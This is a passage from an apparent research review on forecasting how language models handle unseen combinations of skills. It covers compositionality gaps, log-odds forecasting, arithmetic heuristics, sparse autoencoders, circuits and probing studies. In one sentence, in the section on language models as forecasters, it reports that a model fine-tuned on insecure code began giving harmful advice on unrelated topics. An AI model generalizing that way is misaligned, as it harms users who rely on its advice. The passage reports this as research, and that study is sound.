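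Zhao and colleagues believe that the model learnt a general ability to combine skills. The best evidence is its score on pairs of skills that it had only practised singly, such as those in logic and common sense. That score was 43% after training on single skills and 75% when the training also included pairs of literary and rhetorical skills. Their explanation seems right to me, although some of the gain could come from practice with requests for several skills at once. For a forecaster, this means that the number of skills combined in each training text can matter more than the single-skill scores. In one comparison, the model scored 11% on sets of four skills after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, but only 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills each.

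### Both steps right, the answer wrong

Testing the parts of each item separately shows whether a model failed on a combination because it lacked one of the parts, which average scores can't show. Suppose a model can name the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne) and can give John Boyne's year of birth (1971). If it can't say what year the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, the failure must come from combining the two steps. The *compositionality gap* is the share of items the model gets wrong among those for which it gets both steps right.

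Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022, using GPT-3 models and questions about celebrities and general knowledge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested newer models on 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic and translating a word's opposite into Spanish. For a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. The model had got both steps right on these items, so multiplying its scores on the separate steps would have predicted success on nearly all of them.

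A forecaster also could not have told from the separate steps which tasks the model would do badly on. The share of items on which the model got both steps right varied between tasks, but it did not correlate with the share on which it also got the combined answer right (r² = 0.00).

Across four of the tasks, the gap shrank from 72% to 39% between the smallest and the largest Llama 3 models, but not at all between the two largest. The gap was smaller for models that reason in writing before they answer, at 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are a poor guide to today's gap, because newer models have since replaced those four and each result is based on only 100 examples per task.

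These tests are also made somewhat harder by the prompt, which contained ten worked examples, such as book titles with years, but no instruction. The model had to work out what the question was, so some failures may come from misreading the task. Whatever the cause of the failures, the practical advice for a forecaster is to run a few dozen combined items of each kind and estimate the gap for that kind directly.

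### Using the pairs already run

An evaluator who has run some of the pairs can use them to forecast the rest. One simple method works with odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. A rate of 90% means odds of 9, and 80% means odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. In an additive model, every skill contributes a fixed amount s to the log-odds of any pair it belongs to:

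ln(p / (1 − p)) = s₁ + s₂

Suppose an AI model passes metaphor with red herring 90% of the time, metaphor with modus ponens 60%, and irony with red herring 80%, and we want to forecast its success rate on irony with modus ponens. The odds for the three tested pairs are 9, 1.5 and 4. Replacing red herring with modus ponens divides the odds by 6 when the other skill is metaphor. The additive model assumes the same is true when the other skill is irony, so it predicts that the odds fall from 4 to 2/3, a success rate of 40%.

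If the model then passes irony with modus ponens only 10% of the time, its odds are 1/9, a sixth of the forecast. That factor of a sixth, or −1.79 in log-odds, is the estimated interaction between the two skills. Percentages would work less well, because subtracting the same 30-point shortfall from a pair forecast at 20% would give a negative success rate.

Whether a result shows an interaction depends on the rule for combining scores, though. A forecaster who multiplied rates instead of odds would assume that modus ponens cuts the success rate by a third, and would forecast 53% for the new pair. An actual result of 47% would then look like a negative interaction, although it would look positive under the log-odds model. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore pick one that shows the interaction they hoped for.

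For the list of 20 skills, the model has 20 numbers to estimate. With 40 tested pairs, each skill could appear in four of them, and an ordinary logistic regression would then give forecasts for the other 150. Which forecasts are possible depends on which pairs are tested. The three results above can't be used to forecast metaphor with irony, for example, because each pairs a figure of speech with a move in an argument. Testing red herring with modus ponens as well would make that forecast possible.

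Zhao and colleagues' averages allow a rough check of the additive model. They report scores for pairs of literary and rhetorical skills, pairs of other skills, and pairs from the whole list, about half of which combine one skill from each group. These scores imply a score of about 51% on the mixed pairs, averaged over two language models, each tested before further training and after each of three versions of that training. The additive model forecasts 52% from the unmixed pairs.

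This also counts against Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that skills of different kinds are harder to combine. But although the forecasts were good on average, some were far off. For one version, the forecast was 63% and the calculated score was 41%. For another, the forecast was 78% and the calculated score was 95%. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of these errors, and the three sets of pairs also used different topics, so I would not put much weight on the check.

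### Rating what a task demands

All the methods so far need a list of skills made for the particular test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a single list for all tasks. A language model rates each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it contains.

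In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle's demand may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the forecast is failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

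For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program (a random forest) on about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 language models, the program learnt to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They graded its forecasts with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random forecasts score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

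The program's AUROC averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not trained on, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its probabilities were also realistic on average, even on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same forecasts from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. A simpler program that used the average meaning of the words fell to 0.48 there, no better than guessing.

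This is impressive for forecasts that need only ratings of the question and the model's past results. But the program did worst on new benchmarks with OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, where a forecaster might most want help. Its AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on these benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of very hard questions and of varied mixtures of demands in the training data. They expect wider coverage to fix most of it, which is plausible but untested.

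The method is particularly good at handling questions that repeat the same skill. A question made up of ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, is much harder than a single sum but requires no more mathematical ability. The scale for the amount of material captures this difference. Without it, an evaluator might conclude from a failure that the model is bad at arithmetic.

Other combinations are more of a problem. Zhou and colleagues held out tasks and benchmarks, so they did not test whether the program can forecast new combinations of demands it was trained on separately. The program also gives the same forecast to any two questions with the same ratings. For example, a rater would probably give SCAN's "jump twice" and "turn left twice" the same ratings, so the method would not have predicted how differently Lake and Baroni's networks did on the two.

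### Language models as forecasters

Some researchers have tried using language models to make the forecasts. One low-compute way to predict how a model will behave after further training is to put a few of the training examples in its prompt and see how it answers questions on other subjects. These predictions are often wrong. For example, a model trained on insecure computer code can start to give harmful advice on unrelated matters, but putting the same examples in a prompt doesn't have that effect.

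The researchers therefore trained a language model on many cases in which they knew the result. They showed it examples from one subject, such as bad career advice, and a question from another, such as finance. It learnt to give the answer that a copy trained on those examples had given. A model with four billion parameters did this better after training than before, including for subjects it had not practised on. A model with half a billion parameters did not beat simple methods, such as reusing the results of other training runs.

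These were fairly easy cases, since a person who has seen bad advice spread to a few subjects can guess that it will spread to others. The researchers failed to reproduce surprising cases in models small enough for their experiments, so they could not test the method on such cases. Their forecasts were also about how training carries over from one subject to another, which is a different problem from forecasting combinations of skills. The same training method might work for combinations, with single-skill results and some tested pairs as the input, but the experiments did not test this.

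### Rare interactions

The behavioural methods are good enough for some purposes. An evaluator who wants the average score over many combinations can estimate it from a random sample of them, and a theory of the model is unlikely to give a better estimate. If some skills are harder than others in every pair, the additive model should identify most of the weak pairs.

The additive model will miss an interaction that affects only a few untested pairs. Suppose it forecasts 90% for each of 150 untested pairs and is right about 145 of them, but the AI model succeeds only 10% of the time on the other five. The average forecast is then off by less than three percentage points, but the forecaster has given no warning about any of the five, even if one of them is dangerous. The results on the other pairs contain no sign of the problem, so the forecaster would need other evidence, such as the training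 data, similar failures in other models, or a correct account of how this model combines the skills.

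## What if the model does not divide the task into the evaluator's skills?

Forecasting from scores on separate skills assumes that the model uses those same skills to build its answers. If the model divides the work differently, a combination that looks new to the evaluator may be routine for the model, and the forecaster will then expect failures that don't happen. What the evaluator counts as one skill may also be several unrelated skills in the model, in which case the forecaster will miss some failures.

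For example, the standard way to work out 47 × 36 on paper is to multiply digits, carry and add. An evaluator could test a model on each of these skills and, if it had them all, forecast that it would get 89 × 67 right as well. But *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate how a model can solve one problem and fail on a very similar one.

### Rules for ranges of numbers

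One possible reason is that the model has no general skill of carrying, only many narrow rules that each work for some numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found such rules in four language models, including Llama3-8B. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, without written steps. To locate the calculation, the researchers replaced the activity of one part of the network with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much this changed the answer. This narrowed the calculation down to about 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of Llama3-8B's 16 later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there.

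One of these neurons was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron has only a small effect, but many together can pick out the right answer. As a simplified example, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours 155 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three, and it is the correct answer to 226 − 68. Combining rules this way doesn't require borrowing digits. Llama3-8B reads "226" as a single symbol, so it doesn't receive the digits separately.

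Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to rule types they had defined. They then tested the rules by ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what depends on it. Disabling all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covers, and had less effect on other problems. This is good evidence that the rules contribute to the answers. But people chose the rule types, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

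If a model calculates like this, two pairs of problems show how an evaluator's forecasts could go wrong:

- 288 − 124 = 164 requires no borrowing, while 226 − 68 = 158 requires borrowing twice. An evaluator who had tested only the first kind might forecast failure on the second. But both answers lie between 150 and 180, so some of the same rules apply, and the model may succeed.
- 526 − 68 = 458 requires exactly the same borrowing as 226 − 68. An evaluator would expect the model to do equally well on both. But the rule for 150 to 180 is no help with 458, and if the rules for that range are weaker, the model may fail.

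A mismatch can also make skills appear to interact when they don't. Suppose a model has one set of rules for carrying with small numbers, which works 95% of the time, and another for large numbers, which works 40% of the time. If 90% of the problems in the evaluator's carrying test use small numbers, the model scores about 90%. Multiplication produces larger numbers, so perhaps only 10% of the carrying in the combined task involves small ones. The success rate for carrying then drops to about 46%. The evaluator would conclude that multiplying interferes with carrying, when the rate dropped because the combined task used the weaker rules more often.

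Even someone who knows about the rules may be unable to forecast the errors. Nikankin and colleagues expected that Llama3-8B might fail on problems covered by too few rules, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. The two groups differed only slightly in how strongly the neurons together favoured the correct answer.

### Partial solutions from training

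A model's narrow rules may reflect the examples it was trained on. To study this, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, broke multiplication problems down into partial results. For 7 × 49, the first step is 7 × 9 = 63, so one writes down 3 and carries 6. The next step is 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The problem 7 × 89 has the same first step, so a model trained on it has already seen part of the solution to 7 × 49.

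Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but did far worse on larger ones, even when its training included the written steps. The partial calculations for problems it got right had appeared in training much more often than those for problems it got wrong. The researchers concluded that such models mostly match parts of a problem to calculations from their training, without learning a general method.

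The link with training frequency is only a correlation, and common partial calculations may also belong to easier problems. The failures on larger problems also don't establish whether the model uses the school method, because a model that uses it but makes occasional mistakes would fail on them too. If each step were 98% accurate and mistakes were independent, only about 36% of 50-step calculations would be free of errors.

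Correct answers with wrong steps are stronger evidence. Dziri and colleagues tested four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from the additional training, and found that 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. A forecaster who checked the steps would have expected those answers to be wrong. The written steps matched the evaluator's list of skills, but they evidently did not fully determine the answer. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many problems and their answers during pretraining.

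They also forecast which parts of an answer a model could get right by a shortcut. For this they calculated how much knowing some input digits X reduces the uncertainty H about an output digit Y:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y given X)) / H(Y)

The result is 1 if the input digits determine the output digit, and 0 if they give no information about it. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so its gain is 1. For example, 47 × 36 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. The first digit of a product is also fairly easy to guess from the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned these patterns, and their wrong answers were often partly right. A forecaster can use this method to predict what a wrong answer will look like without knowing whether the model can carry.

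A model can also master all the skills on the evaluator's list and still make little use of them in the combined task. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained small Llama-type models from scratch on multiplication and two component skills, adding numbers and multiplying a number by a single digit. The models learnt both components perfectly. But they needed more examples to learn multiplication than to learn both components, and practising the components hardly helped compared with training on multiplication alone. Three other tasks gave similar results.

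Thomm and colleagues suggest that the models did not reuse the components. Another possible reason, for multiplication, is that the evaluator's list of skills was incomplete. Long multiplication also requires shifting the partial results by adding zeros before summing them, and the models had not practised this step separately. The researchers also found that models trained only on a combined task learnt one of its components more easily afterwards, so their solution to the combined task may have contained something like that component.

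### Subnetworks for named skills

Other networks seem to divide a task much as a person would. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures of two shapes. In three pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and in the fourth, one of these conditions failed. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn only what the whole arrangement looks like.

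To find out which, the researchers searched for a small subset of the network's connections that could judge "inside" on its own. If the network handles the two conditions separately, this subnetwork should do better at "inside" than at "touching", and the network left after removing it should do better at "touching". They ran the same kind of test on the language model BERT-Small, using subject-verb agreement.

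Most, but not all, of the results were consistent with separate subnetworks. One image network had a compact subnetwork for "touching", but its processing of the number of shapes seemed to be spread throughout the network. The results for number and two other cases did not differ significantly from those for networks with random connections. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in language models but not in image networks.

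These results are evidence against the view that neural networks only match whole patterns. They don't show that the named skills are the only or best way to divide what the network does, because the method can find only skills that researchers name in advance. Lepori and colleagues also leave open whether separate subnetworks help with new combinations. They point out that a system can represent colour and shape separately and still call a blue circle red because it has rarely seen blue. So a model may fail on a combination even if the evaluator's list of skills matches the model's own division of the task.

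### Later models

Newer models can multiply much larger numbers. In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems right in Dziri and colleagues' test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models get more than 50% right for numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapses at four digits and all the models tested fail at 15. Dziri and colleagues' figures were therefore not a lasting limit, but the failures at 15 digits could come from either narrow rules or occasional mistakes in a general method.

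*Close enough?* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B, a recent small model, became less accurate as problems required more carrying, for almost every problem size tested. An evaluator can therefore use "carry" as a skill when forecasting this model's average score, whether or not the model carries internally.

Balter and colleagues found an even simpler predictor, which they call arithmetic load:

load = total number of digits × number of non-zero digits

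The load formula predicted accuracy fairly well across several model families. Accuracy was often close to zero when the load exceeded 100, which is the load for multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. But 47 × 36 and 89 × 67 both have a load of 4 × 4 = 16, so the formula can't predict which of them a model will get wrong.

The evidence for narrow rules comes from models released by 2024 that had to answer immediately. Many current models write out their working first, which may be closer to a method people would recognise, though not necessarily the one on the evaluator's list. Balter and colleagues compared the probabilities that two Qwen3-VL models assigned to short descriptions of different methods. Both models gave higher probability to splitting one of the numbers, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, than to the column method taught in schools. This is evidence about how the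 models would describe their working, but they may calculate differently.

### Looking for the model's own division

An evaluator might try to get the list of skills from the model itself instead. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a dictionary of units, using only a few at a time. Researchers can often interpret the units, for example as "blue" or "square". The units would be natural candidates for the model's own component skills if every good dictionary contained the same ones.

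A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of units for describing a model's activity, and dictionaries of different sizes don't appear to contain the same units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared such dictionaries for two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They inserted units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt the model's activity more accurately. Many units improved its accuracy, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Of the 1,536 units in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size.

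A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because its units are often combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six units, and "blue square" would use two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each coloured shape, and "blue square" would use only one. The training method favours the larger dictionary because it rewards using few units at a time. Leask and colleagues found units that combine simpler ones by training another autoencoder on the units of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

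This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define held-out combinations by looking inside the model. "Blue square" is a combination of two skills in the small dictionary but a single skill in the large one. Leask and colleagues reasonably advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the purpose, but a forecaster should choose it before seeing the results. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they don't rule out a unique set of units.

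Researchers also look for *circuits*, small sets of a network's parts that preserve some behaviour when the rest is disabled. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how trustworthy such findings are. They trained Transformers to write the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Some proofs needed one rule, such as the rule that derives "p and q" from p and q. Others combined rules, as in a proof of "(p and q) or r".

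Sheng and Fu compared a normal network with one that had 75% of its connections set to zero. For each, they picked the ten attention heads (the parts that move information between words) with the most connections in the circuit. The two sets had an average overlap of 0.67, where 1 means identical, or about eight heads in common. But many heads were tied, and the software picked among them in the order they were listed. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head. The networks and circuits had not changed, so the tie-breaking rule had produced the apparent agreement.

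Other findings were more stable. The three training conditions ranked in the same order by circuit size when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. The researchers also found that circuits for combined proofs could contain parts absent from all the circuits for the separate rules. In the sparse network, disabling all these extra parts lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

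This network apparently used something for combined proofs that is not in a list of the separate rules. The evidence is limited because the test used one training run and because smaller sets of the extra parts were not consistently more important for combined proofs than comparable other parts. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

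### Checking the list of skills

The skills an evaluator tests may not match how the model divides the task. If "carry" or "modus ponens" works as a single skill for the model, scores should change little when the evaluator makes small changes to how that skill is defined or tested.

The evaluator can first change how the prompt presents the skill. Balter and colleagues gave models the same multiplication problems as numerals, number words, pictures and, where possible, audio. Accuracy often depended on the form, although the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form the researchers checked. Without that check, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a lower score came from misreading the numbers or multiplying them incorrectly. For a writing skill, the prompt could describe modus ponens without naming it. If the log-odds model shows a strong interaction between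 irony and modus ponens with the original wording but almost none with the new wording, the forecaster shouldn't expect the interaction in prompts that are worded differently.

The evaluator can also split the skill. In the invented carrying example, separate scores for small and large numbers would be 95% and 40%, and the apparent interaction with multiplication would disappear once the evaluator used the right score for each problem. The two scores have to differ by more than chance would explain. With 100 problems in each half and a success rate of about 90%, a gap of up to about 8 points could easily be due to chance. If part of the skill has hardly been tested, the evaluator can't assume that the model has it. Loula and colleagues made a similar objection to SCAN's "jump" split, arguing that it gave the network too little chance to learn the word.

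A third check is to replace a skill with an equivalent one. "What must be added to 68 to make 226?" has the same answer as 226 − 68, and a person could solve it by the same subtraction. But Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. A model might therefore do well on one version and badly on the other. The evaluator should swap the skill in both the single-skill test and the combinations, because the scores could stay the same while the interactions change.

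A list of skills that passes these checks may still not match how the model divides the task, since a large collection of narrow rules could also pass if the rules were about equally reliable. This mismatch would hardly affect forecasts about similar problems. If a check fails, the evaluator can define the skill more narrowly or split it in two. But splits, like interactions, can look significant by chance if the evaluator tries enough of them, so the evaluator should confirm a promising split on new problems before changing the list.

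## Do measurements inside a model improve forecasts of its behaviour on unseen inputs?

Measurements inside a model have improved predictions of its behaviour in some experiments, and in several cases they helped most when the new inputs or training conditions were very different from the familiar ones. But none of the three most relevant studies used such measurements to forecast which held-out combinations a particular model would fail on. The studies deal with *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ systematically from those used for training or for the initial evaluation. These include held-out combinations, but also other inputs such as questions with typos.

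### Testing for a known mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones without an answer key. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, builds on earlier research into how models solve particular tasks. They reasoned that a model's answer to an unfamiliar problem is probably right if the model uses the same mechanism it uses to solve familiar problems, and probably wrong otherwise.

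In one task, the model has to give the name that occurs only once. For "Anna and Ben were working at the station. Ben decided to give a book to", the answer is Anna. On the account that Huang and colleagues adopted, the model works out whether the name it needs came first or second, and then copies the name from that position. They located the part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activity that holds the position, using prompts the model had answered correctly. They could then check its answer to a new prompt, for example one with the names of Chinese poets:

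1. The model reads "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the station. Li Bai decided to give a book to", and answers "Du Fu", the second name.
2. The researchers copy the activity that should hold the position and insert it while the model is processing the prompt about Anna and Ben.
3. If the copied activity really means "second", the model should now answer "Ben" instead of "Anna".
4. The researchers repeat this with other familiar prompts. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely it is that "Du Fu" was right.

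*Value probing* is a variant that needs less computation. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the position from the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't clearly distinguish "first" from "second" on a new prompt, they predict that the model's answer is wrong.

The main baseline was output confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer. Huang and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks, each altered in two ways that made it harder without changing what the model had to do. Half of the answers in each test were right. The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for six of the ten altered tasks.

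| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Output confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that occurs once: Chinese poets' names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Is a price within a range: different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Country of a city: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice: extra option "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
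| Pretend not to know Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tasks. Output confidence was clearly better on the longer Harry Potter passages, and about as good on the reworded request and on the city questions in another language. The table uses the best version of each method, but nobody would know in advance which version would do best. On the price questions, another version of counterfactual simulation scored only 0.62, no better than output confidence.

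In one experiment, confidence also did as well as counterfactual simulation when the change was mild. The model had to name a city's country after seeing two examples. When both examples were from Vietnam, its accuracy was 89% instead of the usual 90%, and both methods had an AUROC of 0.93. When both were from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. This suggests that internal measurements are most valuable to a forecaster when outputs become misleading.

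But the researchers changed names, currency signs, spelling and wording in the tasks, and did not test held-out combinations of skills. The model could therefore have used its usual mechanism on every altered task. A new combination may require the model to connect two mechanisms it has never used together, and that connection could fail even if both mechanisms work normally.

Counterfactual simulation also runs the model on the test input, which Chan's prediction evaluation forbids, so it is not a forecast made in advance. The method could be very useful for flagging doubtful answers from a model in use, when nobody knows the right answer. Forecasting the result of a test that nobody has run is harder, because one would have to predict whether the model will use the mechanism on that test.

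### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions that didn't require running the model on the unusual inputs. In this study, which they have since revised, they trained 270 small Transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
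- **Nesting:** the string has equal counts, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, equal count means

o(n) = c(n)

and nesting also requires

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

For example, "(())" is valid under both rules and "()))" is invalid under both. The two rules give the same answer for every training string. They give different answers for "))((", which has equal counts but is badly nested, so a network's answers to such strings show which rule it learnt. This is close to a held-out combination, since equal counts and bad nesting both occur in the training data but never together. Unlike with a held-out combination, though, neither answer is wrong, because the training data fit both rules.

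The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps connection strengths small. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks with each combination of settings, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. Every network got at least 99% of ordinary strings right, so those scores didn't help tell them apart. On the unusual strings, 66 networks always followed the equal-count rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged the unusual strings only by their first bracket. They can't have done this with ordinary strings, or they would have got half of the invalid ones wrong.

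Li and colleagues used a network's attention on ordinary strings to predict its rule. The network classifies a string at a marker at the end, and from that marker each attention head can attend more to some brackets than to others. In "()))", the third and fourth brackets are *violations*, because by then more brackets have closed than opened. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it attends clearly more to one group than to the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. They expected that a network with such a head would apply the nesting rule to unusual strings too.

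The predictions were mostly right. Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% rejected most of the unusual strings, as the nesting rule requires. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head, so its absence was a less reliable sign of how a network would behave.

The revised version includes a baseline forecast that uses only the network's depth, width and weight decay. It is similar to Chan's control group, which has only basic facts about a model. Li and colleagues also tested a statistical program that used general features of the attention, such as how much of it fell on the last tenth of the string. They first fitted each forecasting method to 150 networks and tested it on the other 120. They then held out all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay to test the methods on unfamiliar settings.

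| Basis of the forecast | AUROC, familiar settings | AUROC, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention features | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For networks with familiar settings, forecasts based on the settings were more accurate than forecasts based on internal measurements. For new settings, forecasts based on the settings were hardly better than chance, and the internal measurements were much more useful. The two internal methods did about equally well, although one used general features that don't involve nesting. The advantage therefore came from access to the network's attention, and the interpretation in terms of nesting added no accuracy. That interpretation did make the forecast easier to understand, and a researcher could have guessed the link between attention heads and nesting before seeing any results on unusual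 strings.

In practice, running a network on a few strings such as "))((" would be an easier and probably more reliable way to find out which rule it follows than inspecting its heads. A prediction evaluation rules this out, because those strings make up the test. But an evaluator who is free to run them would have little reason to look inside these networks.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

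Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether networks apply the nesting rule with their hierarchical heads. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. If the heads helped to apply the rule, networks should follow it less after the change.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend to violations. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to non-violating brackets. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. The sign-matching heads had apparently been suppressing the rule, even though networks that had them were more likely to follow it. Disabling one head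 at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unusual strings. They compare their approach to genetics studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. Such a link can help predict how a painkiller will affect someone, even though dyeing their hair wouldn't change the effect.

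Li and colleagues got this surprising result when they classified the heads by their behaviour on unusual strings, but a forecaster would have to classify them from ordinary strings. When the researchers did that, ablation tended to make networks with either type of head follow the rule less. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings attended to violations on unusual ones. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but the heads that suppress the rule are not quite the ones a forecaster would have identified in advance.

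Testing a mechanism only on familiar inputs can be misleading. On ordinary strings, the ablations reduced accuracy by just 0.6% on average, and a network's drop in accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its change on unusual strings. Someone who tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. The networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

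### The same approach with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger Transformers that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the answer is "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because here they are the same word. The test used sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

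All the networks had the same design and training settings, and all scored perfectly on ordinary sentences. They differed essentially only in their random starting values and the order of the data, so a forecaster could not have used settings or scores to predict how each would treat the new sentences. The forecaster needed information about the individual network, as with COGS, where copies of one design also differed on new combinations.

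In 59 of the 79 networks, the researchers found a head that, on most ordinary sentences, placed at least a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network began its question. Of those 59 networks, 76% mostly moved the correct auxiliary in the new sentences. That was 85% of all the networks that did so.

The forecast is only slightly more accurate than a constant guess. The percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks mostly moved the correct auxiliary, so always predicting that outcome would have been right about 67% of the time. Using the head would have been right about 72% of the time. A method that ranked held-out networks did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.76, so the heads do contain some information. Ablating them made practically no difference to the networks' answers, so as far as these ablations could detect, the heads neither supported the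 rule nor suppressed it.

### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measured how a network represents combinations directly. A *homomorphism* is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. For example, the logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

log(x × y) = log x + log y

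If a network's internal representations work like this, one can calculate its representation of "jump twice" from those of "jump" and "twice". *Homomorphism error* measures how far this calculation is off:

HE = average of d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are two expressions and e₁ ∘ e₂ is their combination. Φ gives the network's internal activity for an expression as a list of numbers, and d is the distance between two such lists. The researchers train ⋆, a small program, to predict the activity for the combination from the activity for its parts. An error of 0 means the prediction is perfect.

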